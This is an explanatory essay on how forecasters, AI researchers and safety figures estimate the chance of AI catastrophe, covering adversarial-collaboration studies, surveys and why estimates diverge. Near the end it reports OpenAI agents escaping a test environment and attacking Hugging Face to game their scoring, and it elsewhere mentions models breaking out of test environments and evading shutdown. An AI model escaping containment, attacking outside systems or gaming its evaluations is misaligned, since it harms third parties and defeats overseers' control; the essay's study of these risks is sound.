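The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI is 0.38%, which the institute sometimes rounds to 0.4%. Other numbers in circulation come from different questions or groups. The same superforecasters gave 1% for extinction from any cause and 9% for a catastrophe from any cause. The 0.12% that Liam Robins used in 2025 matches the final median of the sceptics in the institute's second study, a much smaller group.

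### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote several readers who thought the tournament had been a poor test. One suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before. Another, who had taken part, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. A third said the discussion had tailed off.

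The institute designed the second study, in April and May 2023, to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The institute recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasons well. It also recruited eleven people whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

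The sceptics read a series of essays setting out the case for concern and questioned specialists in three group sessions. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The institute paid by the hour, up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

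The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse so severe that the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It left out a takeover in which many people lived on under AI rule.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
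|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they hardly moved as a group.

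Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them explained that governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which lowers the figure in this study but might not lower a P(doom) that counts disempowerment.

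The sceptics also disagreed among themselves. Their lowest starting estimate was one in a billion, a million times below the sceptics' median. The institute's experiment with the public showed that people handle tiny probabilities badly, so some of that range may have little to do with what the sceptics believed.

The groups also disagreed on a question that didn't depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

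### How much a crux is worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030, and asked how each answer would change a person's estimate of catastrophe. It wanted questions likely to change people's minds, so it weighted each change by the probability of the answer that would cause it.

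Suppose Maya puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 25% chance that by 2030 testers will find an AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown. If they do, her figure will rise to 35%, and if they don't, it will fall to 15%. Her expected change is:

(0.25 × 15) + (0.75 × 5) = 7.5 percentage points

She also sees a 1% chance that an AI will start a war by 2030, which would raise her figure to 90%. If no such war happens, her figure will fall only to about 19.3%, so the expected change is:

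(0.01 × 70) + (0.99 × 0.7) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The war would alarm Maya far more, but the question about testing is the better crux because she is likely to learn more from it. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate this expected learning on a logarithmic scale, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can be a bigger change of mind than one from 15% to 18%. They then compare the result with what the person would learn from being told whether the catastrophe will happen. By that measure, Maya can expect to learn about 4% as much from the question about testing as from the full answer.

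A similar calculation shows whether a question would bring two people closer together. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The institute illustrates this with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

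| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Testers don't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the first answer a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the institute combined into about 22%. The expected gap is therefore:

(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) ≈ 21.7

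That would close about one percentage point of the 22.7-point gap. The institute reports 1.2 points, or 5.35%, apparently because it applied the percentage from its logarithmic measure.

Yael herself should not expect even that much narrowing. If she uses her own 31.5%, her average future estimate is 22.9%, the same as her current one. The expected narrowing comes from Blake's greater confidence that the testers will find nothing, in which case Yael would lower her estimate. Each side can expect the other to move toward its view, but it would be inconsistent for either to expect its own estimate to move in a particular direction.

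The medians show the same pattern. If testers found nothing, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to about 23%. If they found the abilities, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at only 1%. Some concerned participants said that finding the abilities would reassure them a little, because it would show that testing worked. Robins notes that AI models broke out of their developers' test environments in 2026, but an escape does not by itself show that a model can support itself and evade shutdown.

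No question could be expected to move the sceptics very far, either. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because a higher chance would put the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. A small expected change is therefore partly due to starting low, and doesn't prove that a person is stubborn.

Several popular subjects of debate were useless as cruxes. The median person on either side would not have changed their estimate at all on learning whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government would require tests before developers release AI systems. The concerned group cared more about progress on alignment, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems that actually sought power, so evidence that settled one side's doubts would often not have changed the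 other side's estimates.

### Similar fears on different timescales

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being, caused by either misaligned AI or people misusing AI.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
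|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. If asked for a P(doom) over a thousand years, counting all the listed outcomes, the groups would give 40% and 30%, but if asked only about an existential catastrophe by 2100, they would give 20% and 0.12%. Someone who saw only the second pair of figures would think the groups had almost nothing in common.

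Although the two groups' answers to the wider question look similar, the groups give weight to different outcomes. The concerned group's median probability that an AI will deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics put more weight on outcomes such as people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse. Their median for that by 2100 was 4%, compared with 2% for the concerned group.

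Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Many important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars. AI might be slow to gain the physical abilities it would need to control resources. People might also build powerful AI but decide against using it widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave these last possibilities a 20% chance, five times the concerned group's figure.

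The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Some participants took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI had arrived. For these sceptics, the disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives was more important than the one about whether it is coming soon, which is where Shapira's Doom Train starts.

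### The 2026 panel

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It covers 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, according to Murphy and colleagues, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, using the tournament's death threshold.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
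|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, according to Robins | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which gives no superforecaster or public medians for this question. The last row therefore relies on Robins's account of the survey. He says that experts and the public both gave substantially higher estimates, but he does not give the figures.

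Robins doesn't say which speed of progress the superforecasters were assuming either. Their estimates are very close to the experts' figures for slow progress. If the superforecasters were also assuming slow progress, the two groups now nearly agree, but that would be hard to reconcile with his statement that the experts' estimates were substantially higher.

The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Some forecasters expected such disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which would explain how someone could expect serious accidents and still give a very low P(doom).

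For a catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% in 2022 and, if Robins's figure is right, 2.4% in 2026. That is almost no change over four years in which AI improved greatly. Robins says their estimate has risen since earlier waves of the survey. However, the topics the institute lists for recent waves, such as robotics and the economy, don't include catastrophes, so he may have been thinking of an older study.

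Experts appear less worried than in 2022, when their median was 12%. Even the 2026 experts who assumed rapid progress gave only 10%. But the 2026 panel is a different and broader group. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The estimate may have fallen only because the institute asked different experts. To find out whether anyone changed their mind, it would have to ask the 2022 experts again.

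Forecasts of AI progress have changed more clearly. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years later than the experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts' date. If superforecasters still think catastrophe is less likely than the experts do, it cannot be because they expect slower progress.

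### Why the two sides stayed apart

The second study makes it much less likely that the tournament's result arose because the superforecasters had not heard the arguments properly. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written itself. Both knew, for example, that the sceptics thought too many things had to go wrong in too short a time, and that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem.

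It is easier to list an argument than to understand why someone finds it convincing, and some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them. The concerned group also spent less than half as many hours on the project as the sceptics, so the sceptics may have understood the case for doom better than the concerned group understood the case against it.

The choice of participants also made convergence less likely. The sceptics had already been through the tournament and stayed below 1%, so anyone whom those months of argument had persuaded that the risk was higher was no longer eligible. The study shows that further argument does little to change the minds of people who have already resisted a lot of it. It provides less evidence about newcomers, such as those who changed their estimates after a single evening at Harvard.

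Weak incentives may also have played a part. The institute could not reward anyone for being right about 2100, and in the second study it paid people for their time, whether or not they changed their minds. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and they made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They may have allowed themselves stronger opinions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. But someone who honestly believes AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would show the same pattern of forecasts. Better incentives might have produced more careful numbers, but they seem unlikely to close a 200-fold gap in odds on their own.

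Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humans are hard to wipe out. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. Each side could then demand a lot of evidence before moving from its starting point. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, while the concerned group accepted multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics also argued that extinction required many things to go wrong, while the concerned group argued that survival required many things to go right.

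The cruxes also show how little each side trusted the other's experts. For the concerned group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say they had halved their estimates. If they did, the group's median would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said such a change would make no difference to them.

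The sceptics' top question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 5% or more. If so, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Superforecasters seem far from that threshold, since those in the 2026 panel reportedly gave only 2.4% to the much broader event of AI killing a tenth of humanity.

It is reasonable to adjust your estimate when well-informed people you trust change their minds, because they have probably learned something. But if each side trusts only its own experts, news that one group has changed its mind can widen the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would, on average, move a typical pair about 10% further apart. The researchers would probably not halve their estimates, in which case the concerned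 participant would become more worried and the sceptic's estimate would not change.

Distrust may be a result of the disagreement as well as a cause. One sceptic wrote of the alignment researchers that "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating". He had heard their arguments and found them weak, which is a fair reason to give their future opinions less weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so their forecasting records don't settle which group to trust either.

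Scientists who work with their opponents often keep their original views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants in such projects, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists in those projects can often run an experiment to test the point in dispute. The people arguing about AI could only agree on what to look for, and they will not know most of the answers until 2030.

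## How far researchers differ in surveys, and why

The Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks with 22 people and learned a good deal about the reasons for their views. Surveys of AI researchers reach thousands of people for a few minutes each, so they are better at showing how widely opinions vary than at explaining why.

### Three surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading conferences and journals. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). Each person received a random selection of questions, so only 655 answered the version used in the table below, which asked about extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years.

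AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. The answers therefore don't reflect researchers' reactions to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the main question, which had no time limit, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, with answers up to 100%.

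In February 2026, before a Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, and the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

| | Researchers, 2023 | Researchers, 2024 | Summit attendees, 2026 |
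|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 655 | 1,489 across three wordings | 59 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% | Not stated |
| Cause named | AI | AI | None |
| Period | 100 years | No limit in the main wording | Before 2100 |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Mean | 14.4% | 18.3% | 34.1% |
| Middle half of answers | 19.9 points wide | 1% to 25% | 14% to 50% |

The summit's 25% is not strictly a P(doom), because the question did not mention AI, although AI presumably accounts for most of the figure in this group. One attendee thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

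Between 2023 and 2024, the researchers' median answer to the main question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in answers can double the median. The two rounds also had different respondents, so the change does not show how many individuals became more worried.

Opinion on the pace of AI may have changed more. In 2023, about 35% of researchers said slower global progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the questions were different, and the newer survey may have reached a different kind of researcher.

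Some accounts of older surveys confuse a probability with a share of respondents. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median researcher in both the 2016 and 2022 rounds put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the 2016 result as 5% of experts predicting such an outcome. These are very different findings, because if every expert gave a probability of 5%, none would be predicting disaster.

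### Why the mean exceeds the median

If the median is 10%, a researcher's estimate can be at most 10 points below it but up to 90 points above it. Very high estimates therefore pull the mean upwards.

The 2024 quartiles show how strongly. Suppose everyone in the lowest quarter said 1%, everyone in the next quarter said 10%, and everyone in the third said 25%, which are the highest answers the quartiles allow. To produce the survey's mean of about 18%, the top quarter would still have to average about 37%:

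(1 + 10 + 25 + 37) ÷ 4 ≈ 18

The lower three quarters must have averaged less than this, so the top quarter averaged more than 37%, perhaps around 50%. That top quarter of researchers accounts for at least half of the mean.

The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but a headline such as "AI researchers see a 10% chance of catastrophe" gives a false impression of agreement.

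The middle half of the summit attendees' answers runs from 14% to 50%, and the middle half of the researchers' runs from 1% to 25%. The attendees disagreed more in percentage points, since their range covers 36 points and the researchers' covers 24. But the researchers disagreed more in odds, because going from 1% to 25% multiplies the odds by 33, while going from 14% to 50% multiplies them by about 6. Many of the researchers disagree about whether the danger is negligible, but none of the 59 attendees thought it was, since their lowest answer was 5%.

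A researcher with a substantial P(doom) may still be an optimist. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that machines able to outperform humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. That group makes up about a third of all respondents.

### What the people who didn't answer might think

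With a response rate of 10%, the missing answers matter a great deal. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the danger at 10% or higher. If only 30% of the people who ignored the invitation would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%:

(0.10 × 51%) + (0.90 × 30%) ≈ 32%

Nobody knows whether the researchers who didn't reply are less worried than those who did. People who find the subject silly might delete the email, as Astral Codex Ten suggests about earlier surveys, but so might worried people who are busy. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of response bias in 2023 and found none that would change the results much. However, they could only test for differences in what they knew about non-respondents, which did not include views on extinction.

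Who is invited also affects the result. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. These researchers see the newest systems first. It is unclear whether including them would raise or lower the average, since they may know more about the dangers but have also chosen to build the technology.

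Self-selection is much stronger at the summit. People who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of preventing existential catastrophe, and those who do might not be invited or want to attend. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their views and given them memos by leading members of the community to read. An organiser replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos, which, even if true, doesn't address how the guests were chosen. The result shows how worried people in this field are, but it shouldn't be taken as the opinion of AI experts in general.

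Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way AI Impacts framed its questions about extinction. AI Impacts also asked about more familiar dangers. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening economic inequality. These questions make the survey more balanced, but they do not remove the effects of wording on the extinction figures.

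### Field's survey of beliefs and knowledge

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed about 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those emailed were authors at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Others were doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts, or safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

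Respondents first rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms were:

- the AI alignment problem
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on
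- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the main objections in 42 interviews with AI experts, which he extracted with a language model. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

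| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
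| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

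Field found two patterns in the answers. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view tended to believe that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that others exaggerate the danger. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Preferences about AGI followed the same split. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AI off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built.

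The two views are clusters of beliefs, and the experts do not divide neatly between them. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both (43 + 77 − 100 = 20). Someone could sensibly agree with both if they think the public debate exaggerates a danger that still deserves work. Despite the paper's title, Field's results are levels of agreement with statements, not probabilities, so they can't show how far apart the two views would be as P(doom) figures.

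Many respondents did not know AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's summary wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people knew the term well, so the 15% represents roughly four people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (the correlation squared), so Field goes too far in calling the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong.

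### Does knowledge make people worry?

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching researchers the basic ideas would make many of them more concerned. But concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read safety research than people who think the danger is imaginary.

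Membership of a community could also produce the correlation. Safety researchers learn the terms on the job, and nearly all take the danger seriously. Field's occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, which would mean only eight safety researchers. Even so, their answers differ so much from everyone else's that, judging from the averages, being a safety researcher has a correlation of about −0.4 with believing the risks are overstated. If it also had a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence (an invented but plausible figure), those eight people would create an overall correlation of about −0.2 between knowledge and scepticism (−0.4 × 0.5), even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else.

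People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though far fewer knew the term. Familiarity with "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky coined in 2004, is an even poorer test of understanding, because it mainly shows that someone has read a particular group of writers.

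Field included a small experiment that could have helped to settle the question. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The passages were:

- a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- a warning about several new technologies by the engineer Bill Joy
- a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
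- as a comparison, a *WIRED* article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment can't show that knowledge has no effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and five minutes of reading is very different from learning a subject.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. At the Harvard event, newcomers raised their estimates after hearing the case for doom, while the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's second study barely changed theirs after a median of 80 hours of work. Perhaps learning about the danger mainly affects people who have not yet formed a view. Finding out would require following the same researchers for several years and recording whether they read about the danger before or after they began to worry.

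### Where the differences come from

No survey has divided the whole spread among its causes, but there is some evidence about several of them.

| Source of disagreement | What people differ on | Evidence of its effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Event, period and condition | What they count as doom, by when, and assuming what | Experiments have tested some wordings |
| Timelines | When powerful AI will arrive | Weak correlation at the summit |
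| Alignment and human response | How hard control is, and whether people will act in time | Mostly separate questions, not linked to P(doom) |
| Starting assumptions | What to expect before hearing any evidence | Participants have described them, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Deference | How far to adjust for other people's opinions | No measurement in these surveys |
| Community and employer | Whom they learn from and work with | Groups differ, but the cause is unclear |

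People answering the same survey can be estimating different events, so two who expect the same future can give different answers. One summit attendee would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were left. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A third asked how much most people control their own lives even now.

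How a survey defines catastrophe can affect its results much more than which experts take part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if people carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That is less than the damage Carlsmith cites for Hurricane Katrina, so someone could accept all these estimates and still have a P(doom) near zero.

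If the 18 risks were unrelated and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). That is far above the 62% chance that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave to an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, even though their question set a lower threshold for deaths and covered a much longer period. The most likely reason for the gap is that the 18 risks overlap. For instance, a single cyberattack could count as a weapon, a dangerous capability and a result of competition.

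Personal estimates are also based on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Like Soares's 95%, this figure leaves out the chance that people change course.

Differences in AGI timelines seem to explain little of the disagreement about risk. At the summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. One reason is that everyone's date for a 50% chance of AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, which leaves decades for a catastrophe before 2100.

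The AI Impacts surveys show a similar pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' combined forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean answer to the main extinction question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. That question has no deadline, so a researcher who thinks advanced AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives has no reason to change her answer. Timelines should matter much more for an estimate of the risk over the next ten years. Rapid progress may also matter because it leaves less time to prepare, which could be why experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought it would make a catastrophe by 2050 more likely.

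Researchers also disagree about alignment. In 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. The survey listed eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, and the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not was taking actions to gain power, a central step in the argument for doom. Grace and colleagues report these answers separately from the extinction estimates, so readers can't tell how much a person's view of alignment affects their P(doom). None of the three surveys reports how likely respondents thought it was that people would contain a dangerous system, although Carlsmith and Robins differ most on this question.

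Starting assumptions are harder to measure, because people rarely know what they would have believed before hearing any arguments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics and the concerned group both described their starting assumptions, but neither group quantified how much these affected its final estimate.

Deference to other people's views is just as hard to detect. AI Impacts asks what probability "you" put on extinction without saying whether to allow for those views, so its results probably mix inside views with adjusted figures. Some researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues think. When asked about the date of human-level AI, 44% said they did not disagree much with the typical researcher, though individual forecasts varied enormously. People who don't realise how far their colleagues differ from them cannot adjust sensibly. Researchers may not want to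 adjust either, since 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Communities and companies

Estimates also differ between professional groups. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20% in a survey from 2012–2014, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people, found that staff at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, gave much higher estimates than the others, as one reader had predicted.

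People who already expect doom are more likely to apply for a job at MIRI, so the pessimism of its staff does not show that working there makes people pessimistic. Colleagues may then reinforce the belief. Comparing people's estimates from before they joined with their estimates a few years later would help separate the two effects.

Group membership also leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. The average answers of researchers in the 2023 survey and attendees of the 2026 summit are about 18 points apart, but individuals typically differ from their own group's average by about 23 points among the researchers and 24 among the attendees (the standard deviations). In a sample with equal numbers from each group, group membership would explain only about an eighth of the variance. This calculation is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but it suggests that people disagree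 with their own colleagues more than is often assumed.

There is less evidence about employers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, because Palisade approached its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams are over-represented.

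The interviews suggest why a company's staff might not have typical views. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. If enough people like Ladish leave, a survey of the remaining employees will show less concern, even though nobody has changed their mind. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

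### Similar figures, different reasons

People who agree on a probability may still disagree about what to do. At the summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more spending on that risk, and those who expected it later tended to want less. An attendee who fears misaligned AI and one who fears a dictator using AI could both answer 25%. Better alignment would reassure the attendee who fears misaligned AI, but it might alarm the other, because it would give the dictator a more reliable tool.

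Sceptics disagree among themselves in the same way. In their written answers to Field, one expert thought neural networks could never produce AGI, so the argument for doom fails at its first step. Another accepted that language models have a broad understanding but said they have no motivations or objectives. A third thought the real danger was slow damage to society, such as inequality and the loss of a shared view of the facts, rather than rogue AI. Several rejected the method of prediction. One compared forecasts based on recent AI progress to naively extending Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors, until it requires transistors smaller than physics allows.

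Two sceptics in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* raise further objections. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts the step from designing a deadly virus to physically making one. He compares this to assembling Lego without instructions, and points out that drug design would be easy if such things usually worked. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the prediction is stated in a way that no one could prove wrong. Someone can agree with Khlaaf without believing the probability is low.

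The same evidence would therefore affect these people differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored them and game it. The attack is evidence against the view that AI systems will remain passive tools, though the agents were still pursuing a goal that came from the test. It has little bearing on Xing's objection, because breaking into computers does not require handling a biological virus. An automated laboratory that could reliably make new organisms from an AI's designs would matter much more to him, even if the AI did exactly what its users wanted.

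## Whether the figures can be tested, and how they are used

A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain can check the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, she knows how far to trust her own 80%. One common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

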